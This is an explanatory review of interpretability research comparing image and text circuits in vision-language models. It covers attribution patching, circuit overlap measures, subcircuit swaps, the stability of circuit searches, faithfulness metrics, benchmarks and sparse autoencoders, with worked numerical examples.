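Each task pairs a typed question with data that come either as token text or as an image.

| Task | Data as token text | Data as an image | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | "book tree book cup cup ball tree" | Generated picture of seven such objects | How many trees are there? |
| Arithmetic | A typed sum of two two-digit numbers | The sum in black on a white background | What is the result? |
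| Spatial ordering | Sentence giving the colours of four objects in a row | Computer-generated scene with four coloured objects | What colour is the third object from the left? |
| Factual recall | "Dennis Rodman" | Photograph of him | What sport does this athlete play? |
| Sentiment | Description of a scene, cut to 20 tokens | Generated picture of such a scene | Is this scene happy, sad or neutral? |

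All the tasks except arithmetic, whose images are rendered text, compare token text with pictures.

To make the two forms equivalent, the researchers checked the number of objects in each generated picture by hand and discarded photographs that revealed the answer, such as a basketball player holding a ball. The models' abilities still vary a lot. Pixtral is better at counting pictured objects (66.1%) than typed ones (49.3%). It gets only about a quarter of the sums right in either form, which makes its circuit for that task hard to interpret.

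### Estimating what each component contributes

A component here is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. To measure its importance, one would ideally patch in its activation from a counterfactual prompt, meaning another prompt from the same task with a different answer, and see how much the model's preference for the right answer changes. There are far too many components to do this one at a time. Nikankin and colleagues instead used attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effect for all components together:

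E(u) = | (a′ − a) · (1/k) Σᵢ ∂LD(eᵢ)/∂a |, with eᵢ = e′ + (i/k)(e − e′) for i = 1 … k

Here a is the activation of component u on the original prompt, and a′ is its activation on the counterfactual one. LD is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer. The derivative measures how LD responds to a small change in u's activation. The method averages this derivative over k blends of the two prompts' input embeddings, e and e′. The researchers used k = 5.

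The blends matter because a component's effect can level off. Suppose a component's activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, and changes evenly between them as the prompts are blended. Each unit of activation adds 1 to LD up to an activation of 2, and anything above that adds nothing. Patching the component would therefore lower LD by 2, but the slope at the original prompt is 0, so a score based on that gradient alone would be 0. At the five blends, the activation is 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, and the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, so the score is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 2.

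The score is still an approximation. It is also an absolute value, so a component that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can rank as highly as one that pushes it towards the right one.

The researchers averaged each component's score over three quarters of the prompts, ranked the components, and took the smallest set of top-ranked components that was over 80% faithful on the remaining prompts. The faithfulness test actually replaces activations, so it can reveal when the gradients have badly distorted the ranking. As with any faithful circuit, components left out might have been able to do the same job.

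Nikankin and colleagues report that the circuits contain, on average, 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images, though the individual sizes in their appendix average about 5% and 13%. They expected image circuits to be larger, since an image occupies more positions and each position has its own copy of every component. Seven of the fifteen image circuits contain exactly 20% of the components. Two of those seven are over 90% faithful, so the search may have skipped smaller circuits that would also have been faithful enough.

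### How much the circuits overlap

The researchers divided each circuit by position. Data positions hold the image or its text equivalent, query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the model produces its answer. The researchers' maps of component importance differ between these regions.

The researchers could match query and generation positions between the image and text versions of a task because the wording is nearly the same. Typed words have no counterparts among the image patches, so at data positions they compared only which heads and neurons appeared, regardless of position. They calculated the IoU separately for heads and neurons and averaged the two figures, because neurons far outnumber heads and would otherwise dominate the result.

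Two circuits will share some components by chance, and more if they are large. The researchers corrected for this with random circuits of the same sizes:

normalised IoU = (IoU − IoU_random) / (1 − IoU_random)

For example, in a model with 10,000 components, a text circuit of 700 and an image circuit of 1,500 would share about 105 components if both were chosen at random, which gives an IoU of 105 / 2,095 ≈ 0.05. If the real circuits share 300 components, their IoU is 300 / 1,900 ≈ 0.16, and the normalised score is (0.16 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.11. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a score of 1 means the circuits are identical.

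The image and text circuits shared an average of 18% of their components. The normalised overlap was close to zero at data positions, 12% at query positions and 38% at the generation position, where it varied between tasks. Sampling noise and unequal circuit sizes could account for some of the difference, which the next section examines. The study's appendices don't settle this because they don't test whether a second search would find the same circuits. Their extra experiments test the attempt to improve accuracy described below.

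The near-zero overlap at data positions is the least surprising result, since image patches and word tokens enter the decoder as very different vectors. The 12% overlap at query positions is more surprising, because the question is almost identical in both forms. The circuits at those positions consist mostly of components whose activity depends on the data. In arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, the original and counterfactual prompts ask the same question, so a component that responds only to the question has the same activation on both and scores zero. The low overlap therefore suggests that different components pick up or process information from a picture and from typed words, even at positions where the words are the same.

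### Swapping subcircuits

To test whether the different components still do the same work, Nikankin and colleagues built hybrid circuits. They took a text circuit, replaced its query subcircuit with the one from the image circuit, and measured the hybrid's faithfulness on typed prompts. They also did the reverse on image prompts and averaged the two results:

½ [ F(D_text ∪ Q_image ∪ G_text, typed prompts) + F(D_image ∪ Q_text ∪ G_image, image prompts) ]

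D, Q and G are the data, query and generation subcircuits, and F is faithfulness. The swap exchanges the choice of components, not their activations.

The hybrid circuit's faithfulness is rescaled so that 100% matches the original circuit and 0% matches a circuit with random components in place of the swapped part. For example, if the original circuit scores 0.82, the version with random components 0.30 and the hybrid 0.77, the hybrid's rescaled score is (0.77 − 0.30) / (0.82 − 0.30) ≈ 90%.

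Swapping the query or generation subcircuits had little effect, but swapping the data subcircuits reduced faithfulness to about the level of random components. The researchers concluded that different components perform the same functions at query and generation positions, while the data subcircuits perform completely different functions.

Given the first conclusion, the 12% overlap is not good evidence that images and text have separate circuits at those positions. If the image circuit's components can also process the question in a typed prompt, then the search on typed prompts left them out because other components contributed more, not because they can handle only pictures.

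Another possible explanation is that a few components may account for most of a circuit's effect, whereas IoU counts every component equally. If the 12% that the query subcircuits share includes the most important heads, a hybrid could remain faithful even if the other 88% do quite different things. This is even more plausible at the generation position, where the overlap is 38%. Two experiments could test it: swapping only the components that aren't shared, with random components again as the baseline, and measuring how faithful the shared components are alone. Nikankin and colleagues report neither experiment.

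The conclusion about data subcircuits seems too strong. Suppose one set of components turns image patches of a tree into a code for "tree", and another set turns the typed word into the same code. Swapping them would reduce faithfulness to the random level because each would fail on the other's input, even though both produce the same output. The swap therefore shows that the two subcircuits can't replace each other, but they may still compute the same thing about the tree. Whether they do is the more interesting question for a concept detector.

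In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) later applied the same tests to speech. They compared typed statements, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font", with synthetic speech of the same kind in the models Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. These results are about audio, not images, but they help show what the tests can detect.

| Positions | Overlap, images and token text (Nikankin and colleagues) | Overlap, speech and token text (Cho and colleagues) | Effect of a swap in both studies |
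|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Near 0 | About 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio, over 0.40 in Ultravox | As bad as random components, or nearly |
| Query | 0.12 | 0.54 to 0.68 | Small |
| Generation | 0.38 | 0.66 to 0.89 | Small |

The high figures for speech show that the method doesn't always find low overlap at query positions. In Ultravox, the data subcircuits share many components, yet swapping them still ruins performance. Sharing components is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for subcircuits to be interchangeable.

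Overlap doesn't reliably show whether circuits have the same function in text-only models either. Li and Subramani used a similar scoring method on the Gemma-2 models and found that the circuits for any two of their tasks had an IoU between 0.62 and 1.00. In some cases, the circuits for Boolean logic and for the Mary-and-John sentences were identical, even though the tasks are different. These circuits were made up of heads and whole MLP blocks, so high overlap was easier to reach than it would be with single neurons.

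### Moving late image activations to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at the data positions, where the two forms differ most. For each image patch, they found the token in the matching typed prompt whose activation at the same layer had the highest cosine similarity to the patch's, and averaged these similarities over the patches. The average rose gradually through the layers, but by the time it was high, the later positions had already received much of their information from the image.

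The researchers suspected that the text-like activations appear too late in the network to be useful, and tested this with back-patching. They ran the model on an image prompt and recorded the activations at the image positions in a later layer. They then reran it on the same prompt, inserting those activations at the same positions in an earlier layer. In some versions they moved activations from a block of three or five consecutive layers instead of one.

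Accuracy on image prompts rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and token text. The gains were uneven, with Pixtral gaining 17.8 points on sentiment and Qwen2 gaining 0.3 on factual recall. Without the Pixtral result, the average gain over the other fourteen combinations of model and task would be about 3.7 points.

These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many pairs of source and destination layers for each model and task and reported the best. In a model with 40 layers, the search they describe covers 399 pairs for each of three block sizes. Qwen2's gain of 2.1 points on sentiment is about five more correct answers if they scored all 245 images, and the best of several hundred attempts could easily gain that much by luck. The results on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, are somewhat more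 reassuring. The three models gained 3.2, 4.0 and 4.6 points on 3,000 questions, although the researchers searched for good layers there too.

Back-patching gives the model extra computation because the image activations pass through some layers twice. As a control, the researchers also back-patched the data positions of typed prompts, which are already in text form. The gains were smaller than for images in roughly 79% of cases, but for factual recall in Qwen2 and Gemma-3, the control did better at more than half of the layer settings.

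This control leaves little room for improvement. Qwen2 and Gemma-3 are already 99% accurate on typed arithmetic, and all three models are at least 97% accurate on typed sentiment, so no intervention could add more than about one point for those two models on arithmetic, or three points for any model on sentiment. Smaller gains on typed prompts were therefore partly guaranteed, whatever caused the gains on images. A fairer control would use typed prompts hard enough to lower accuracy to that of the image version.

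Repeating the procedure gives some evidence that extra computation is not the whole explanation. Rounds after the first lowered accuracy for all but one combination of model and task. The researchers attribute this to activations drifting away from anything that occurred in training, but that drift could also hide a benefit from more computation.

Back-patching shows that the decoder's earlier layers can use image activations from its later layers, so the picture doesn't stay in a form that only a dedicated image pathway can process. The experiment doesn't show whether the components that produce those activations could also process typed words.

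### From a task to a concept

A circuit for counting trees includes whatever affects the answer, such as components that keep a tally, and not only the components that detect trees. Two models could therefore recognise trees in exactly the same way and have different circuits for counting them.

Factual recall is the task closest to recognising a concept, since the model has to identify Dennis Rodman from his face or his name. But the search averages each component's score over all the people and landmarks in the task, which for Qwen2 meant about 312 typed prompts. If a neuron responded only to Rodman and scored 3 on his prompt, its average would be about 0.01, and the search would probably discard it. A neuron like CLIP's Trump neuron could therefore exist in these models without appearing in either circuit. Studying a heart detector would require a search over many prompts about hearts,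 with counterfactuals that change only the heart.

The definition of a component can also make circuits look more different than they are, because a single attention head at two positions counts as two components. If a head collects information about pictured objects at the word "many" and about typed objects at the word "tree", it does the same job in both circuits but adds nothing to the overlap. This can't explain the result at data positions, where the researchers ignored position and still found almost no overlap beyond chance. It might explain some of the low overlap at query positions, and recalculating that overlap without position would be a simple check.

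### Routes from the picture to the answer

All the prompts in these comparisons contain a typed question, even when the data are an image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that the question's role depends on the task. They describe two routes by which visual information can reach the last token, where the model answers. On the direct route, the last token attends to the image patches. On the text-mediated route, the question tokens first take in information from the patches, and the last token then gets it from the question tokens. "Text-mediated" refers only to the token positions the information passes through. The study has no tasks with typed data, so it doesn't compare a pictured heart with the word "heart".

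Earlier studies disagreed about which route models use. Most blocked attention between groups of tokens, which shows what a model can do without a route. Salazar and colleagues used activation patching to see which route a model normally relies on. They ran the model on two images with different answers to the same question, then copied the question tokens' activations at every layer from one run into the other. The question tokens then carried information about one image while the image patches still showed the other. The table gives the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that matched the image represented in the question tokens.

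| Task | Simple coloured shapes | Benchmark images, mostly photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Relating one object's position to another's | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Locating one object in the image | 0.0% | 89.9% |

The model used the direct route for recognition and the text-mediated route for spatial relations. For locating an object, it switched routes when photographs replaced plain shapes, possibly because it first has to find the object among distractors. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

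To see when the information moves, the researchers also patched one layer at a time and calculated

restoration = [ P(ỹ | patched run) − P(ỹ | original image) ] / [ P(ỹ | other image) − P(ỹ | original image) ]

where ỹ is the right answer for the other image. If its probability is 0.02 with the original image, 0.98 with the other image and 0.80 after patching, restoration is 0.78 / 0.96 ≈ 0.81. For spatial relations, patching the image tokens worked in the early layers and stopped working after the middle ones, by which point the question tokens carried the answer. For recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer.

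The prompt can also change the route. Listing the permitted answers after the question shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route, although accuracy stayed about the same. Paraphrasing the question did not cause this shift.

Blocking attention would have misleadingly suggested that the direct route from the image to the last token played no part. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the image, recognition of shapes stayed at 100% because the question tokens also held the information. With random noise in place of the image, and the question tokens' activations copied from a run on the real one, the model still identified every shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. Without an image, its accuracy on the photographs was 9.6%. This resembles the self-repair that other researchers found in text-only models, except that here the compensation is nearly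 complete.

The spare route may also work in the other direction. For spatial relations among shapes, 98% of answers had followed the question tokens, yet preventing those tokens from attending to the image lowered the score by only 10.5 points. The information may have taken the direct route instead, or passed through special formatting tokens, which the experiment did not block.

The results are less consistent in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. Patching again suggested that recognition uses the direct route. But when Salazar and colleagues prevented the question tokens from attending to the image, accuracy on shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image, so the direct route was evidently not enough by itself.

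These experiments patch whole groups of tokens and don't identify the heads or neurons involved, but they affect how to interpret the swap test. If the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied also bypass the question tokens in some tasks, then swapping the query subcircuit in those tasks would barely reduce performance, because the subcircuit contributes little. Swapping in random components would barely reduce it either, leaving little gap between normal performance and the random baseline against which to judge the result. The test is more informative for spatial ordering, where the question tokens probably matter, than for tasks that only require recognising something.

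The same applies to a search for a heart circuit. A model may take the answer straight from the image patches when the question is "What is this?", but it may pass the information through the question first when it has to choose between "heart" and "star" or say whether the heart is left of the star. The search would then find different components for the same picture, so a comparison with the typed word "heart" has to use the same question and the same list of permitted answers.

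## How much do two circuits differ when only the sample or the method changes?

Nikankin and colleagues found low overlap between image and text circuits, but they reported one search per modality for each model and task. Two searches on text prompts alone might also find different circuits. Until someone measures how much those circuits differ, the low overlap is weak evidence that images and text use separate circuits.

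### Comparing a modality with itself

Suppose a researcher finds an IoU of 0.12 between a model's image circuit and its token-text circuit for counting hearts (the numbers here are invented). She then splits the typed prompts into two halves, runs the same search on each, and compares the resulting circuits. If their IoU is 0.60, the search finds much the same components when only the sample changes, so the drop to 0.12 needs another explanation, and a split between image and text is a good candidate. If the IoU between the halves is only 0.15, switching to images lowers it by just 0.03, which could easily be noise.

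Matched prompts can bias this comparison. If every typed list has a picture of the same objects, the image and text searches run on the same content, while the two halves of the typed prompts contain different content. The fair comparison is between the first half of the typed prompts and the second half of the pictures.

The researcher also needs repeat runs on images, because one modality may give noisier results than the other. Suppose images and text use exactly the same circuit, but each search finds only a random share p of its components and nothing else. Two repeat runs should then have an IoU of p / (2 − p). An IoU of 0.60 for typed prompts implies p = 0.75, and an IoU of 0.15 for images implies p ≈ 0.26. A typed search and an image search should therefore overlap at

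(0.75 × 0.26) / (0.75 + 0.26 − 0.75 × 0.26) ≈ 0.24

An observed 0.12 is half of that, which would be some evidence of a split, but much weaker evidence than if both modalities had repeated at 0.60. Real searches also pick up irrelevant components, so the formula is only a rough guide.

### What circuit size allows

Two circuits of different sizes can't reach an IoU of 1. If they hold fractions a and b of the model's components, then

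chance IoU ≈ ab / (a + b − ab)

maximum IoU = smaller fraction / larger fraction

The first formula generalizes the previous section's calculation for random circuits. The second gives the maximum overlap, which occurs when the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. For the average circuit sizes that Nikankin and colleagues report, 7% for text and 15% for images, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05 and the maximum is about 0.47.

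Their normalised IoU corrects for chance but keeps 1 as the ceiling. At these sizes, a text circuit wholly contained in the image circuit would score only (0.47 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.44. One can put the real maximum in the formula instead:

size-adjusted IoU = (IoU − chance IoU) / (maximum IoU − chance IoU)

The previous section's example, with a raw IoU of 0.16, had a normalised score of 0.11. Its size-adjusted score is 0.26.

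The ceiling of 0.44 shouldn't be applied to the published overlaps for query and generation positions, because the 7% and 15% are averages over whole circuits. The ceiling has to be computed separately for heads and neurons, and for each group of positions, model and task. At query positions both prompts contain nearly the same words, so the two circuits may be close in size there. If they held 6% and 7% of the components, the ceiling would be 0.86. At data positions, where a picture occupies many more positions than a short list, the sizes could be much less equal. But a low ceiling can't explain the result at data positions, because an overlap no better than chance stays near zero whatever the ceiling is.

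Random circuits are also an easy baseline to beat, because some components matter for almost any prompt. Li and Subramani found IoUs of at least 0.62 between circuits for different tasks. A better baseline is the overlap between the circuit for counting hearts and a circuit for an unrelated task in the same modality.

### Repeat runs in language models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) directly measured the overlap between repeat runs. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three text tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. Their circuits consist of connections between components, and they scored each connection with attribution patching, the family of gradient methods that Nikankin and colleagues also used.

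One set of repeats used 100 bootstrap samples, drawn from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The other repeats used newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

| What changed between runs | Mean IoU between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
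|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Bootstrap samples gave the least stable circuits, which is odd because a new dataset also contains different prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more stable. That doesn't explain why new samples should be less noisy than resampled ones, so 0.561 may partly reflect how they drew the samples. The last row also leaves out the verb task, which they did not paraphrase.

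Some of the noise comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the effect of each connection, computed exactly, varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the search still has to choose a cutoff in the ranking, and connections near the cutoff can be included in one run and excluded in the next.

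Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the sample. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits that two variants of attribution patching found for the Mary-and-John sentences had an IoU of 0.071. These circuits had only six and nine connections, so this IoU means they shared one. Both also performed poorly, giving the model's own answer on at most 31% of prompts.

The difference between circuits on the date task is harder to dismiss. Two settings of one method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with an IoU of 0.086, when the maximum possible for those sizes is 0.36. Both circuits agreed with the model on about 80% of prompts. A comparison between image and text circuits therefore has to use the same settings for both, and should preferably be repeated with several different settings.

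Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean IoU over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They also note that IoU treats all connections alike, so changes in peripheral connections could hide a stable core.

### Better scores and different wording

A more accurate score can reduce the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, criticise integrated gradients, which multiplies the total change in an activation by its average gradient. This works badly if the activation changes unevenly as one prompt turns into the other.

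Suppose that over five steps, a component's activation goes from 0 to 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. Each unit of activation up to 2 adds 1 to the output, and activation beyond 2 adds nothing, so the true effect is 2. The gradients at the start of the five steps are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Conductance, the score that Wu and colleagues prefer, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2 = 2.

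The tests comparing conductance with integrated gradients used the same three tasks, on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, another family of language models. Each task had about 10,000 prompts, and the circuits compared came from four samples of 1,000. Overlaps were higher with conductance than with integrated gradients, or equal, and the circuits were no less faithful.

Differences caused by prompt wording remain even with more data and better scores. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested verb agreement in GPT-2 small, using several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in the smaller Pythia model.

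This does not necessarily contradict the 0.799 for paraphrases, because the measurements differ. Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets and did not test verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found the clean separation.

In a comparison of image and text circuits, differences in template may matter more than sampling noise. A typed list of objects differs from a picture of them in order, layout and length as well as modality. A sensible control is to compare the circuit for the typed list with the circuit for a typed sentence that mentions the same objects. If those two circuits overlap no more than the circuits for the list and the picture do, modality isn't needed to explain the low overlap between image and text.

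Wu and colleagues also examined models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most weights set to zero, which produces smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, to a comparable extent in one of the two tasks. The increased overlap between templates therefore may not reflect a shared mechanism, since the models may have been reusing the same few components for unrelated purposes.

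### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

A search usually stops when the circuit is faithful enough, so the faithfulness measure affects the circuit's size and therefore how much it can overlap with another circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* re-tests the best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John sentences and which originally scored 87%. The paper varies whether to ablate components or connections, whether to use mean or resampled activations, and whether to ablate every position or only some. Other combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

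The circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name is higher than for the wrong name by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is higher by 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25 ≈ 89%, but the average of the ratios is (75% + 200%) / 2 ≈ 138%. On single prompts, the circuit's score sometimes reached tens of thousands of percent.

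Wu and colleagues argue that most such extremes are harmless. Faithfulness divides by the full model's response, so when that response is close to zero, a tiny difference produces an extreme score. Their results support this, since the prompts with the worst relative scores tended to be those with the smallest responses, and the absolute error on them was usually small. However, prompts on which the model barely does the task can still dominate an average of these ratios. This makes it risky to compare an image circuit with a text circuit at the same 80% faithfulness if the model's responses are weaker for images.

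### Several circuits can be right

Repeat runs detect noise, but they can't show that a circuit is the only one that works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for all the circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork alone and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to describe its neurons as logic gates.

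The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two, and the test checks only whether a circuit can do the task alone, not whether removing it hurts the network. Still, if a heart detector has several routes that each suffice, a search on images could find one and a search on text another, even though both routes work for both images and text. Repeat runs within each modality would then find the same circuit every time, but the low overlap between modalities would not prove a split. To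 establish whether the circuits are really separate, one has to test the image circuit on text and the text circuit on images.

Exhaustive search sometimes finds a single answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of attention heads that carries enough of the information needed for the Mary-and-John sentences. In five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained from different random starts, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. In GPT-2 small itself, no pair was enough and the smallest set had three heads, although all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. A search is more likely to find a single answer when it looks only for the smallest set and uses a strict threshold. The results also show that a split found in one trained network need not exist in another that performs equally well.

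### Statistical tests for a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three strict tests.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
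- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed parts of those.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known beforehand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
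|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming variables in Python documentation, in a small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John sentences, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A fail is more informative than a pass in the first two columns because the null hypothesis there is that the circuit is ideal, so a test with too little data will pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens.

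The two looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. Removing the circuit from any of the four trained models also did more harm than removing an equally large random set from the rest of that model.

The minimality failures matter most for measuring overlap. The researchers could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit, and about 20% from the Mary-and-John circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Suppose an image circuit and a text circuit each have 100 connections. They share 50 essential connections, and the other 50 in each circuit are dispensable and don't appear in the other. Their IoU is 50 / 150 ≈ 0.33, even though their essential connections are identical. Pruning the dispensable connections from both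 circuits before comparing them would avoid this problem.

### Which search method to trust

The benchmark *MIB* compares search methods by the faithfulness of the circuits they find, at ten sizes from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. It uses two scores, CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. CMD is more relevant to questions about how a network works, because it penalises circuits that do better than the model.

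In the original results, random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7. Integrated gradients did best overall, with scores from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama-3.1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, describes a competition that brought small gains. One team averaged the scores of four methods. Another addressed the instability described above by using bootstrap samples to discard connections whose scores changed sign. This second method scored 0.04 or less on the Mary-and-John sentences in all four models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where a simpler method had scored 0.09. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training prompts, perhaps too few to resample usefully.

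Newer methods have changed the rankings again. Compared with the original methods, RelP, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests on Llama-3.1, had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* compared two other methods, JuntaLearner and MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. The reported totals work out to an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance.

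These scores measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, not whether a second search would find the same circuit. All of the benchmark's tasks use tokenized text, so a method that does well on them might still be unreliable on image patches.

### Networks with a known circuit

Measuring how often a search finds the right circuit requires networks whose circuits are known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes the usual way to make them. A researcher writes a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compiles it into weights with Tracr. Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones, so the researcher then trains a new transformer to follow the same program. During this training, exchanging the activations of matching parts must have the same effect in both networks, and parts outside the circuit must have no effect.

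*InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 such transformers, plus one trained to use a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. The training doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied it to 30 more candidates and kept the 8 that passed its check.

*MIB* includes a network of this kind, also for the Mary-and-John sentences. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. The best method, a form of integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Exact patching of each connection scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of random rankings, though it was among the best methods for finding faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. It is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss those that matter only together. Whatever the reason for the low score, a method that finds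 a faithful circuit in one network may not find the true circuit in another.

Even a compiled network may not have one true circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines a Tracr model that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the model carries only the position of each character. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact because positions are the same in every input. Three search methods had seemed to fail on this model because they used resampling, or an approximation of it, while the reference circuit was defined using zero ablation. When the reference circuit matched the methods' type of ablation and all three methods ranked connections, they recovered the circuit perfectly.

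### Planting a split detector and a shared one

The networks with planted circuits in *InterpBench* and *MIB* process sequences of tokens. They don't test whether a circuit search can distinguish a detector with separate image and text circuits from one with a shared circuit, but another experiment could.

1. Write two programs that detect hearts in pictures and in typed words. The split program checks for a drawn heart and for the word separately, and joins the answers at the last step. The shared program turns both forms into a single code and checks the code.
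2. Train 50 networks to follow each program, from different random starts, and confirm by exchanging activations that they do.
3. Hide which network is which. Search each one for an image circuit and a text circuit, with repeat runs, and label it "split" or "shared".
4. Count the mistakes.

In the simplest version, image patches and word tokens can have separate vocabularies. For rendered text, both the drawing and the word would have to be input as patches.

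Such networks would also show what overlap to expect. If the split network has 20 components for pictures, 20 for words and 5 that join them, its two circuits have an IoU of 5 / 45 ≈ 0.11. If the shared network has 10 early components for pictures, 10 for words and 15 that serve both, the IoU is 15 / 35 ≈ 0.43. If each search finds a random 75% of the components, these values fall to about 0.08 and 0.29. Someone who required an IoU of 0.5 before calling a detector shared would misclassify every shared network like this one.

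The reliability of a "split" verdict depends on both the method's error rates and how common split detectors are. Suppose the method correctly labels 45 of the 50 split networks but also labels 15 of the 50 shared ones "split". If half of all real detectors are split, a "split" verdict is right 75% of the time. If only a tenth are, it is right 25% of the time. Nobody knows the true proportion, so the method needs a low false alarm rate.

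The planted networks should also include harder cases, such as a shared detector that responds weakly to words, or a split detector with backup components. A method that works only on simple networks could fail on a trained model, where a circuit for hearts shares the network with everything else the model has learned.

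## When a sparse autoencoder separates image and text features, is the split in the network?

Circuit searches rank parts that a network already has, such as attention heads and neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own features. When researchers train one on the embeddings of CLIP or a similar model, they often get one feature that fires for pictures of a thing and another that fires for captions about it. The model may represent the pictured thing and the described thing differently, or the SAE may have split a single representation.

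"Text" in this work means captions, and the SAEs take only the two encoders' final embeddings as input, so the results don't cover rendered text or token text.

### How an SAE learns its features

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common design. It turns an embedding x of 512 numbers into a code z of 8,192 numbers, and then tries to rebuild x from the code:

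z = TopK( W_enc (x − b₀) + b )

x̂ = W_dec z + b₀

The encoder gives each of the 8,192 features a score. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. The terms b₀ and b are learned constants. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction, over many images and captions.

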